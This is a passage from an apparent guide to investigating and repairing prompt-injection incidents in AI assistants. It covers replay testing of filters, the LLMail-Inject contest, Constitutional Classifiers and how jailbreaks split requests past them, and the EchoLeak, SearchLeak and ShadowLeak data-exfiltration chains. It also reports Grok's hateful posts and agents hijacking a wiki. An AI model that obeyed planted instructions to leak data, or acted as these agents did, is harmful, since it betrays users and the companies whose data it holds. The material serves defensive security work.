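The simplest way to test each layer is to run the stored text through its filter again. The input classifier originally scored the hostile budget email at 0.41. If the same version gives 0.41 again, the investigator probably has the right text and the right classifier. If it now gives 0.93, either the version is wrong or the classifier originally received different text, in which case it did not miss the attack in the stored text because it never saw that text. An LLM judge needs several runs because its verdict can vary. If it flags the email in 14 of 20 runs, its original "allow" was partly due to chance.

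The investigator can test lower thresholds without new runs by using the stored scores to count how many of that day's harmless emails each threshold would have blocked.

To test how the layers work together, the investigator needs an isolated copy of the application with no route to the internet and an email tool that sends nothing. A false budget figure can stand in for the real one, provided the data loss filter classifies it as confidential. The investigator then switches one layer on or off at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

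Each run has to continue until the assistant finishes. If the data loss filter blocks the email, the assistant receives an error and may try something else, such as putting the figure into a link. A test that stops at the block would record a success for the filter even if the assistant would have sent the figure out by another route.

### More than one root cause

In the trace of the budget email attack, the input classifier missed the hostile email and the data loss filter recognised the figure but only reported it. Testing both layers in both states could give these results:

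| Input classifier | Data loss filter | Does the figure leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the email | Reports only | Yes |
| Catches the email | Reports only | No |
| Misses the email | Blocks | No |
| Catches the email | Blocks | No |

The top row shows what happened. Changing either layer would have stopped the leak, so each team can truthfully say that the leak wouldn't have happened if the other team's filter had worked. The tests can't identify a single root cause, because both failures were necessary for the leak and neither was enough on its own.

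The starting point also affects the result. If the investigator starts from the bottom row, where both layers work, and breaks one at a time, the figure never leaves. Someone who ran only those two tests might conclude that neither layer matters. Leave-one-out fails the same way when an attacker sends a hostile email twice.

CoSAI's response plan includes "root cause analysis" covering data, model, infrastructure and policy, but its advice on the final review refers to root causes in the plural, which is more accurate here. If a company has to name one cause, such as on an official form, it should explain why it chose that one, for example because the team responsible for that layer could have made the fix most cheaply.

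### Grok in July 2025

The best-known public example of this kind of testing didn't involve an attack. On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began posting hateful messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that an update had accidentally reactivated old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours.

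In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI said it had found the responsible instructions through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes part of a system to see what changes. xAI blamed three lines, which instructed Grok to speak bluntly without worrying about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI said that together these lines led Grok to set aside its core values for the sake of an engaging answer and to reinforce any views the user had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech.

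xAI didn't say whether it had removed the lines one by one or in combination. Three lines can be present or absent in eight combinations, and only a test of all eight would show whether one line was enough to cause the behaviour or several had to act together. After deleting the instructions, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad responses, which amounts to replaying the harmful effect with one layer changed.

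The case also shows why an investigator shouldn't assume there was an attacker. Users' posts influenced what Grok wrote, so a log of the worst replies might have looked like a series of jailbreaks. But xAI traced the cause to its own system prompt.

### Asking the model why it complied

xAI published its statement through Grok's own account, but its conclusions came from experiments. Simply asking the chatbot would have been faster and much less reliable.

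When an investigator asks a model why it sent an email, the model generates a new answer from the question and the other text in its context. It has no separate record of the calculations that led to the tool call, so it may give a plausible reason that had no effect on the call. If the hostile email is still in the context, it can also influence the explanation, just as planted text made GPT-4o's citations less accurate in the tests of TracLLM.

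Reasoning the model wrote before it acted is better evidence, since a later question can't have shaped it. But it may still omit what actually influenced the model, and the investigator may not have the full text. Anthropic's interface, for example, can return a summary of the reasoning or an empty field. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent records, warn against confusing what influenced a decision with what justifies it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without being a good reason for it, and a model asked to explain the action may well give a better reason instead.

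The assistant's explanation is still useful as a lead. Suppose the assistant says it sent the budget figure because the request appeared to come from the finance director. The investigator can change the sender's name, keep everything else the same and run 200 replays of each version. If the attack works in 60 of the original replays and 4 of the altered ones, the name mattered. If it works in about 60 of both, the investigator should look for another cause.

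## Turning findings into better defences

Replays often show that any one of several changes would have stopped an attack. The company then has to choose among them, and the quickest to make usually protects only against the attack that has already happened.

### Containment and repair

Staff need to contain the current attack and then repair the defences to stop others like it. In the budget email case, containment means switching off the assistant's email tool, deleting the hostile email from every mailbox that received it and blocking the stranger's address. Staff can do all of that on the day the investigation starts, but the right repair depends on why the classifier missed the email, which they may not know yet.

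Containment also has to undo what the attacker changed. In the support-ticket case, the company would have to withdraw the shared price list and switch the file-sharing notices back on. It would also have to remove the false procedure from the ticket and from the weekly report that repeated it.

Containment measures can be crude because they are temporary. Employees will probably put up with an assistant that can't send email for a day, but not for a year. Once the alarm stops, though, the team may move on without fixing the underlying weakness. Someone might block the attacker's address and close the case while the data loss filter stays in report-only mode, so the next attacker only needs a new address. Giving each measure an owner and an expiry date helps, because the owner then has to replace it with a repair or argue for keeping it.

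### How far each repair reaches

The repairs in this table run roughly from the narrowest to the widest.

| Repair | Failure it fits | What it stops besides the original attack |
|---|---|---|
| Block a string or address | None, but useful for containment | Exact copies |
| Move the threshold | A miss that scored just below it | Other attacks in the same narrow band of scores |
| Retrain the classifier on variants | A miss that scored far below the threshold | Attacks that resemble the variants |
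| Run the filter on the missing route, or on the final form of the text | Uncovered route, mismatched text | Attacks on that route that the filter can recognise |
| Make the verdict binding | Unenforced verdict | Every attack the filter already recognises |
| Remove or narrow a permission | Misplaced trust, split attack, and misses that retraining can't fix | Every attack that needs the permission, however the attacker words it |

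An attacker can get past a blocked string by changing a word. Abdelnabi and colleagues built a blocklist that also covers rewordings. For each sentence from a known attack, a language model writes paraphrases, and the method measures how far each is in meaning from the original. The filter then blocks any new sentence that is no further from the original than the most distant paraphrase. The method has a statistical guarantee, but it covers only paraphrases written by the same model, so an attacker who words things differently may still get through.

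Retraining has a similar limit. One incident provides only one example, so the team has to get variants from a language model or a red team. The classifier then learns whatever those variants have in common. If they all mention budgets, it may learn to flag text because it mentions budgets.

When an attack arrives by a route that a filter doesn't cover, the filter itself may also need repair after the route is connected. In the support-ticket case, the input classifier never received the ticket. Even after the developer sends tickets to the classifier, it might give the false procedure a score of 0.30 and let it through. Running the stored ticket through the classifier would reveal this before anyone declared the problem fixed.

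Making a verdict binding can be the easiest repair. In the budget email case, it means changing one setting to take the data loss filter out of report-only mode. But somebody probably chose that mode because the filter was flagging harmless mail. If it flagged 300 harmless emails a day last month, staff will switch it back within a week unless someone also reduces the false alarms.

Removing a permission works even when the filters don't recognise the attack. An assistant doesn't need to send email while it is summarising it, so the developer can remove the tool for sending email during that task. Hostile text could still distort the summary, but it couldn't make the assistant send an email. The developer also has to check whether other tools could have the same effect. Even with Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses in place, its agent could still send the same customer data by email.

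A permission can also depend on what the assistant has already done. A rule that blocks outside email after the assistant has opened confidential files in a session would stop many attacks split across several messages, because it applies even when each message looks harmless. It would also block an employee with a legitimate reason to send a contract to a supplier, so the rule usually needs a way for a person to approve exceptions.

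### Testing a repair

A regression test is one that developers repeat after every change to catch old faults that have returned. A fully recorded incident makes a good one. The team swaps the real budget figure for a false one, connects an email tool that sends nothing, and runs the stored request. The test passes if the false figure doesn't leave the system by any route.

Each layer also needs its own test. If the data loss filter now blocks the budget email, the test of the whole application will pass even if a later update breaks the input classifier. As with any replay, a single pass proves little because the model's behaviour varies.

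In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password manager company 1Password, wants fixed sets of test attacks to run automatically whenever a team updates the model, changes a prompt or reconfigures an agent. Prompt changes belong on that list because xAI traced Grok's hateful posts to a few lines of instructions.

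If the team trained the classifier on the incident, passing the regression test isn't enough, because the classifier may have done little more than memorise the attack. The team should hold back some variants from training and test on those. Splitting the variants at random inflates the result, because near copies of the same email end up in both the training and test sets. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting their contest data by team and by phase. A company with one incident could instead split its variants by technique, for example by training on emails that imitate a colleague and testing on ones that imitate a supplier.

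The team also has to measure how many harmless requests the repaired filter blocks. Suppose a repair raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. A service with a million requests a day would then wrongly block about 5,000 of them instead of 1,000. If the repair catches five more attacks a day, it blocks about 800 more harmless requests for each extra attack it catches. That might be acceptable for an assistant that can move money, but far too many for one that suggests recipes.

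A small test can easily miss such a rise. At a true rate of 0.5%, a test on 200 harmless messages has a 37% chance of producing no false positives. Even no false positives in 1,000 messages is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 wrongly blocked requests a day in the same service.

All of these tests use existing attacks. A real attacker will see that the old email has stopped working and write a new one, so the last test is to have people try to break the repaired system.

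### LLMail-Inject

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a large test of this kind, an email contest, and changed the defences halfway through. The main phase ran from 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams. The simulated user only asked the assistant to summarise some emails or answer a question about them. To win, a contestant had to write an email that made the assistant send a specified word to a specified address. At the fourth level, the message the assistant sent had to contain a profit forecast taken from another email.

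The contest had 40 challenges, each combining one of four mailbox set-ups, one of two models (Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) and one of five defence options: spotlighting, Prompt Shields, TaskTracker, an LLM judge, or all four together. The organisers explained how the defences worked but kept the system prompt and the exact name of the email tool secret. Contestants were not penalised for failed attempts. After each submission, they learned which stages their email had passed, but they never saw the assistant's answer.

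Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded, but persistent teams did much better than that figure suggests. The table gives the share of teams that eventually beat each defence at the fourth level, out of those that tried, with GPT-4o-mini as the model.

| Defence | Teams that beat it |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker | 44% |
| LLM judge | 32% |
| All together | 17% |

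Combining the defences roughly halved the attack success rate compared with the best single defence. The rate was still well above zero, as one would expect if the defences missed some of the same attacks.

Attacking teams did worst against GPT-4o-mini when the assistant read only two emails, so giving an assistant less text may be a modest defence. But the hostile email also came last in that set-up, and its position may explain part of the difference. When the organisers applied spotlighting to Phi-3 with longer mailboxes, almost no attacks worked, possibly because the model couldn't make sense of the marked-up text. A repair can stop attacks by leaving the assistant unable to do its job, so the tests should include ordinary tasks.

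The second phase ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025, with 110 more teams and 90,916 submissions. The organisers had by then:

- added the paraphrase blocklist, built from successful first-phase attacks
- updated Prompt Shields and moved TaskTracker to newer models
- rewritten the judge's instructions by giving a language model the emails that had fooled it
- added defensive instructions and delimiters to every challenge
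- stripped special formatting tokens from the incoming emails

No submission beat the full set of defences with GPT-4o-mini, though at least three teams beat it with Phi-3. The share of distinct emails that made the assistant call its tool fell from 15% to 10%. The organisers changed everything at once and used only the two simplest mailbox set-ups, so the drop may not be due to the blocklist, which was the newest idea. Abdelnabi and colleagues say they can't tell how much each change contributed.

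The later recall tests are more informative because running each detector on the emails from both phases separates changes in the detector from changes in the attacks.

| Detector | First-phase attacks caught | Second-phase attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
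| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

Updating the text classifier improved its performance by six or seven percentage points on both the old and new attacks, but the change in the attacks lowered it by about 19. The updated classifier therefore did worse against the new emails than the original did against the old ones. A company that tested the update only on past incidents would have recorded an improvement, but more attacks would then have got through.

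TaskTracker moved in the opposite direction. Perhaps the new wording hid the attack from the text classifier but still caused a change inside the model that TaskTracker could detect. If so, that would be a reason to use the two together rather than keep retraining the text classifier.

The judge looks like the best defence except for its false positives. It flagged none of the contest's synthetic harmless emails, but it flagged 5% of 1,000 real business emails from the energy company Enron. The text classifier flagged none of the real emails. Combining the defences, so that a flag from any one of them counted, produced a false positive rate of 10% on the real emails. At that rate, an assistant that reads 10,000 harmless emails a day would lose 1,000 of them. Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that the combination needs further tuning before anyone could deploy it.

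The contest emails are also useful for testing other systems. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, fails less than 5% of the time on older benchmarks built from fixed templates, but it failed 32% of the time on emails from this contest. GPT-5 failed at most 0.2% of the time on older agent benchmarks and 22.8% of the time here. When researchers tried the same attacks unchanged on a simple coding agent, the attacks worked on GPT-4o in 37% of cases, compared with 58% in the email assistant. A company that repairs its email assistant after an attack should therefore test its other agents against the same attack.

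### Constitutional Classifiers

The contest's defenders learned mostly from attacks they had already seen. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tried to make this learning as fast as possible for jailbreaks. Given one or a few examples of a new technique, a language model generates many similar ones, and developers retrain a classifier on them. This worked well against attacks that closely resembled the examples, but developers still had to notice the first attack.

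Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers start from written rules instead. These rules, called a "constitution", describe what a model may and may not help with. A language model uses them to write many harmless and harmful examples, and the classifiers learn from those before any attack. The classifiers are mainly meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests, and an updated version that refused far fewer.

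According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), the first generation of these classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7%. In a public contest, one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many forbidden questions, got past them.

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer, but neither checked the two together. Attackers could divide a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. Both methods also made the model less competent. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, one such attack reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%.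 The gap between those two results worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that lowers the score even less.

Cunningham and colleagues fixed the problem by changing what the filter received. Their "exchange classifier" checks the answer as the model writes it, together with the question. They gave both to the existing type of input classifier and didn't train a new one. The original failure, which had looked like a miss that called for retraining, was closer to inspecting the wrong text.

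The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers, so the team put a lighter one in front of it. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's activations that takes almost no computing power. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and together they did better than two ordinary classifiers.

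At each stage, paid testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
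| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell. The evidence on security is weaker than the last row suggests, because it rests on a single jailbreak. If the final version were only as secure as the first design, the expected number of serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts would be about 3.7, and there would be about a 12% chance of testers finding one or none. The stages also protected different models, and the questions and prizes changed between stages. The final version is probably more secure than the first design, but these figures can't show that it is more secure than the exchange classifier.

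The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the original 2025 work. The version of the first design in the table had a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours. They had found none for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the prize programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Whether testers find a jailbreak therefore depends on their expertise, effort and tools as well as on the filter.

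Anthropic evidently doesn't consider the problem solved. In November 2026, its chief executive announced voluntary safety measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include holding back some newer models from general release until the company's misuse filters improve, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches, 2026), a sceptical blog post. The post notes that Anthropic had released two new models earlier that month. It also objects that the company alone decides when its delayed training run is safe to start. The same objection applies to the filters unless outsiders can test them against a target that Anthropic set in advance.

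### Vassilev's proof

If each repaired filter eventually fails to a new attack, one might wonder whether a perfect filter is possible at all. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues that it isn't. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. The argument goes like this:

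1. Everything an AI system does is computation, so a filter is a program that checks statements. It accepts a statement only if the statement is true and it can verify a proof.
2. A prompt can be of any length.
3. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts. If there were a longest forbidden prompt, adding a harmless sentence at the front would make a longer one that is still forbidden.
4. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts, then, every program that prints them is longer than n bits.
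5. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It prints the first prompt for which the filter accepts a proof that no program of n bits or fewer can print it.
6. If n is large enough, this search program is itself shorter than n bits. If it ever printed a prompt, a short program would have printed something that no short program can print, which is a contradiction.
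7. The search therefore never succeeds. The filter can't prove the statement about any forbidden prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many.
8. Some adversarial prompts will therefore evade any policy.

To put numbers on step 6, suppose the search program, including the filter and the policy, takes a million bits plus whatever is needed to write down n. If n is ten million, writing it takes 24 more bits, so the program is about a tenth of the length it is supposed to exceed. The phrase "the smallest number that no phrase of under a hundred letters can name" has the same problem, because it has fewer than a hundred letters and seems to name that number.

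Steps 1 to 7 correctly apply Chaitin's argument to forbidden prompts, but step 8 doesn't follow from them. The statement that the filter can't prove is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether the filter stops it. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as the ones the policy blocks, so the policy already stops every prompt in the proof.

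A filter that blocks every prompt makes the gap obvious. It is useless, yet steps 1 to 7 apply to it as well as to any other filter.

Vassilev offers a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. It has the same gap as the first. Another difficulty is that, with finitely many prompts, a table listing the right verdict for each would be a finite filter that makes no mistakes. Vassilev's own remarks about the number of possible prompts make clear that such a table would be too large to build or store, but it is still logically possible.

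The conclusion may still be true of every filter people would want to use, for a simpler reason that also appears in the paper. Vassilev's example is a request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use. A historian, a student and a thief could all type those words, and a filter that reads only the text must treat all three the same way, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Blocking every ambiguous request would avoid helping the thief, but it would soon block most of what people ask. This argument doesn't depend on a theorem, but it does assume that the filter has to remain useful.

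### Hard to find, and limited in effect

NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* (2026) presents the result as a reason to keep testing and updating filters. That advice is sound whether or not the proof works. Even if some prompt defeats every filter, the proof doesn't show how to find it, as Vassilev stresses. He hopes that finding a new attack will eventually cost more than attackers can spend.

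The effort needed to break a defence is a better measure of it than whether it can be broken, and testers can estimate that effort in hours. They found four jailbreaks against Anthropic's first design that got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. These figures come from only five jailbreaks and the hours are the testers' own estimates, but a company can use the same measure to compare its defences before and after a repair.

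Attacks take less human effort than such figures suggest, for two reasons. Attackers can reuse a working email, so a hundred hours of work may be spread over thousands of victims. Software can also do much of the searching. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the contest's successful techniques into 12 families and write 500 new attacks from them, with no chance to learn from failures. Ninety worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. The 2% success rate against GPT-5.2 is less of an obstacle when a program can write thousands of emails than when a person has to type each one.

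A company can also limit the damage from a successful attack. Suppose ordinary code outside the model limits the support agent to $50 per order and 20 refunds a day. Even an attacker with a perfect prompt could steal no more than $1,000 a day through refunds. The code checks only the refund amount and the daily count, so no wording in the prompt can change the result. Vassilev counts such controls among the guardrails that his theorem covers, which is another sign that the theorem's last step claims too much.

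A spending limit like this would not stop the agent from sending out the price list, and a programming error could still let a refund over $50 through. But a developer can test the limit far more thoroughly than a classifier, because there are far fewer ways to exceed $50 than to phrase a request. The third part of NIST's advice, after constant red teaming and updates, is to limit the impact of attacks and recover quickly from them.

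### SearchLeak

Microsoft's repairs to Copilot show how hard it is to close a whole class of attacks. The company fixed the chain of flaws behind EchoLeak, which had let an outsider's email extract private data. In June 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described another chain, which Varonis had found in the enterprise version. If the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, Copilot could search their emails, files and meetings on the attacker's behalf, and the results could include password reset links and login codes.

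SearchLeak also used three flaws in sequence. Copilot treated text inside the link as a request from the user. The browser loaded images from Copilot's answer before the safety step had made them harmless. The page's security policy allowed requests to Bing, whose image search would fetch an address on the attacker's server.

| Stage | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| How the hostile text came in | An email that Copilot retrieved | A link that the user clicked |
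| Why the browser loaded the image | The link remover missed a rare notation | The browser acted before the remover had finished |
| How the data left | A permitted Teams service passed the request on | A permitted Bing service passed the request on |

The last row is the most instructive. A repair that stopped the Teams service from fetching outside addresses would block the route EchoLeak used to send data out, but not the one SearchLeak used. Both attacks exploit a policy that trusts a domain without considering what outsiders can use its services to do. Microsoft could look for similar flaws by checking every permitted domain for services that fetch an address the caller chooses. The list of permitted domains in the EchoLeak case had about thirty entries, so the check would be tedious but possible, and Microsoft could repeat it whenever someone added a domain.

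The middle row needs a different fix. Updating the link remover to handle the rare notation wouldn't have helped against SearchLeak, because the remover ran too late. Holding back the answer until the check finished would have stopped SearchLeak but not EchoLeak, whose image address the remover didn't recognise. Blocking all images in Copilot's answers would have closed both routes, though users would have lost some pictures.

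Dor Yardeni, director of cybersecurity research at Varonis, told Underhill that the firm's two Copilot attacks both began with a link containing a prompt injection. The first targeted the personal version of Copilot, and the second, SearchLeak, extended the technique to the enterprise version. A regression test for the first attack would have caught SearchLeak only if Microsoft had also run it on the enterprise version.

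Underhill reports that Microsoft has patched the SearchLeak chain, but doesn't say which of the three flaws it fixed. Fixing any one of them would stop this attack, so a test that replayed the whole chain would pass even if the other two remained. An attacker could then combine them with a new flaw. To catch remaining flaws, the team needs a separate test for each stage, with the protections at the other stages switched off.

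## Gaps in the record

A company can repair only the failures it finds out about, and its records are often incomplete. Evidence can be missing for four reasons.

| Why the evidence is missing | Example | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| No system recorded it | The audit log doesn't name a file that the assistant read | Look for traces in other systems |
| Another company holds it | The model provider's server sent the data out | Ask that company |
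| Someone deleted it | The prompt was 31 days old and the limit was 30 | Look for copies, hashes or scores that outlasted the text |
| The investigator may not read it | Only approved reviewers can open employees' prompts | Ask for approval, or have software check the text |

In each case, the company may search its own logs and find nothing, just as it would if the event had never happened.

### What an empty search proves

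Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an assistant opened a confidential file, then searches the audit log and finds no entry for it. How far that should lower the estimate depends on how reliably the log records such events. If p is the chance before the search and r is the share of such events that the log records, the chance afterwards is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)].

| Share of such events recorded | Chance that the assistant opened the file, given no entry |
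|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 0% | 50% |

The value of r has to describe the event in question, not the average event. A log may record 99% of ordinary file access, but if an attacker knows how to open files without creating an entry, r is zero for that attacker, and an empty search is no evidence that the files weren't opened.

### The Copilot audit gap

Microsoft 365 keeps an audit log of who opened which file. If an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log should name that file. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that it sometimes did not. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he found the problem by accident while testing a product that relies on the log. The omission could happen by chance, but a user could also cause it deliberately.

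After Korman reported the problem, Microsoft told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and assigned no CVE number because customers had nothing to install. On 14 August it told Korman it didn't plan to inform customers.

Microsoft's reasoning holds for the software, which was fixed without any action from customers, but not for the old log entries, because the fix couldn't add the missing file names to them. A hospital that had used the log to show who read patient files would need to know that the log might be incomplete. Microsoft later assigned a CVE number to ShareLeak, which also needed no action from customers.

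The gap had existed for at least a year. The heise online article *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Anyone who knew of the talk could have used the gap until Microsoft closed it, so an investigator can't treat the lack of a log entry from that period as proof that nobody used Copilot to read a file.

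Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a test after the fix in which the log named the files. It also explains that an administrator can recover the text of Copilot's answers from other records, including compliance records in the user's mailbox. If those records survive from before the fix, an investigator could search them for passages from the confidential file. The search would reveal a file that Copilot quoted, but not one that it read and left out of its answer.

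Even when complete, the Copilot audit entries that Microsoft documents contain message identifiers but not the messages. They list the files Copilot accessed, with a yes-or-no field for whether it detected a prompt injection in each, but the documentation lists no scores or thresholds. When Copilot reads a file for someone, the log records a Copilot interaction instead of the usual "file accessed" event, so an investigator who searches only for the usual event would miss it.

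### Unlogged changes in Copilot Studio

Records of administrators' actions can also have gaps. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that four kinds of administrative action left no log entry in tests in August 2025, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged: changing how users sign in to an agent, changing the settings for the agent's own activity log, sharing the agent and publishing a new version. Knowles works for Datadog, which sells monitoring software, but Microsoft reproduced the problem and rated it "important".

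The second gap is especially serious because the agent's own log can include its conversations. Someone with permission to edit the agent could have turned that log off, and the audit log would not have shown who did it or when. An investigator would then have neither the conversations nor an explanation of why they were missing.

Microsoft fixed the logging by 5 October 2025, and Datadog confirmed that all four changes produced log entries. By November, changes to sign-in and to the agent's log no longer produced them reliably. Microsoft worked on another fix, but on 2 March 2026 it told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. Both changes were still being logged unreliably on 10 March, when Knowles published what appears to be the latest public account.

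Some of the missing entries may exist under another name. In February 2026, a user of Microsoft's forum reported that changing an agent's sign-in settings had produced an entry for a changed icon (sachinajjaplar, 2026, *Copilot Studio Auditing*). This is one person's test, but it is a good reason to search for every change to an agent in the relevant period, not only for the expected event name.

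Datadog's researchers made each change themselves, waited a day for the log to update and then searched for the entry. Any company can do the same, but a single test isn't enough. A log that records an event only half the time has a 50% chance of passing one test, but only about a 3% chance of passing five. The tests also need repeating over time, since two of the events passed in October and failed in November.

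For changes made before the fix, Knowles suggests searching the sign-in records and general activity logs. These can identify who was using Copilot Studio at the time, but not which settings they changed.

### ShadowLeak

Sometimes a complete record exists, but the victim doesn't have it. In September 2025, the security company Radware (2025) disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which carries out long research tasks and can read a user's email. An outsider sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked the agent to research something in the inbox, the agent also collected private data and sent it out in the URL of a web request.

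In EchoLeak, the victim's browser made the outgoing request, so the company's network equipment could have logged it, although the entry would have named a trusted Microsoft service. In ShadowLeak, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*, the agent made the request from OpenAI's servers. The data travelled from the mail service to OpenAI and then to the attacker, so it never crossed the company's network.

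Radware calls such attacks nearly impossible for a business customer to detect. This is fair for network monitoring, but the customer would still have had the hostile email, unless someone had deleted it. The mail service might also have logged that ChatGPT read the inbox. Together, the email and the log would show only that theft was possible. The customer would have needed OpenAI's records to find out whether any data was taken, and what it was.

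The timing of disclosure can make this harder. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and SecurityWeek dates the fix to early August. Radware announced the flaw publicly on 18 September. By then, a 30-day log would have covered none of the period when the attack worked.

### Who has which evidence

Suppose a software firm builds the email assistant on another company's hosted model and sells it to the employee's company. The table shows which records each of the three companies would typically have.

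| Evidence | Model provider | Application developer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled context | Yes, until it deletes it | If it logs it | Rarely |
| Scores from the provider's own classifiers | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Scores from the application's filters | No | If it logs them | If the developer shares them |
| Requested tool call | Yes, until it deletes it | If it logs it | Sometimes |
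| Effect of the tool call | Only what the application reports back | Yes | Often, for instance in sent mail |
| Original hostile email | Only the copy in the context | Often a copy | Yes |
| Employee's identity | Often only the developer's account | Yes | Yes |
| Server that ran the model | Yes | No | No |

The application developer has the most complete view, so a customer's contract with it should cover access to logs after an incident. With products such as ChatGPT, the model provider is also the application developer, so the customer depends on one company for nearly everything.

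A cloud company can also hold evidence. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud provider processes the data when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version on Google Cloud. Anthropic processes it when the customer uses Claude in Microsoft Foundry or the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud. To know whom to ask, investigators therefore need to know which service the application used and, on Google Cloud, which version.

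A company that holds evidence of an incident may not volunteer it. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. A wiki's owner can see what agents did to its pages but would normally need the agents' operator to explain why.

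### How long companies keep prompts

Prompts can contain medical questions, legal advice and trade secrets, so there are good reasons to delete them. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them.

The table gives the main terms for OpenAI and Anthropic, with Microsoft's audit log for comparison. The audit log figures come from Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*.

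| Service and terms | What the company keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's developer interface, default | Logs that may contain prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it |
| OpenAI, zero retention | No prompts or answers, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Until review and reporting, for those images |
| Anthropic consumer plans, without permission to train on chats | Chats | Up to 30 days, or 2 years if flagged |
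| Anthropic, zero retention, most models | Classifier results, plus text needed to comply with the law or combat misuse | No general limit given |
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, standard terms | Prompts and answers | 30 days, or longer if flagged |
| Microsoft's audit log | File names, detection flags and message identifiers | 180 days, or 365 with an E5 licence |

Some records can survive under a zero-retention contract. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results under these contracts, so it may be able to confirm that it flagged a request even after the text is gone. OpenAI has to approve each customer for zero retention, so if a company never applied, OpenAI has probably been keeping its prompts in logs for 30 days.

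Keeping flagged text longer has the same weakness as keeping only the traces of blocked requests, because it leaves out the attacks that the classifier missed. Anthropic's October 2025 consumer terms let the company keep a flagged chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. If a classifier misses a jailbreak, the chat falls under the 30-day limit, and the user can also delete it.

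### Anthropic's change of policy

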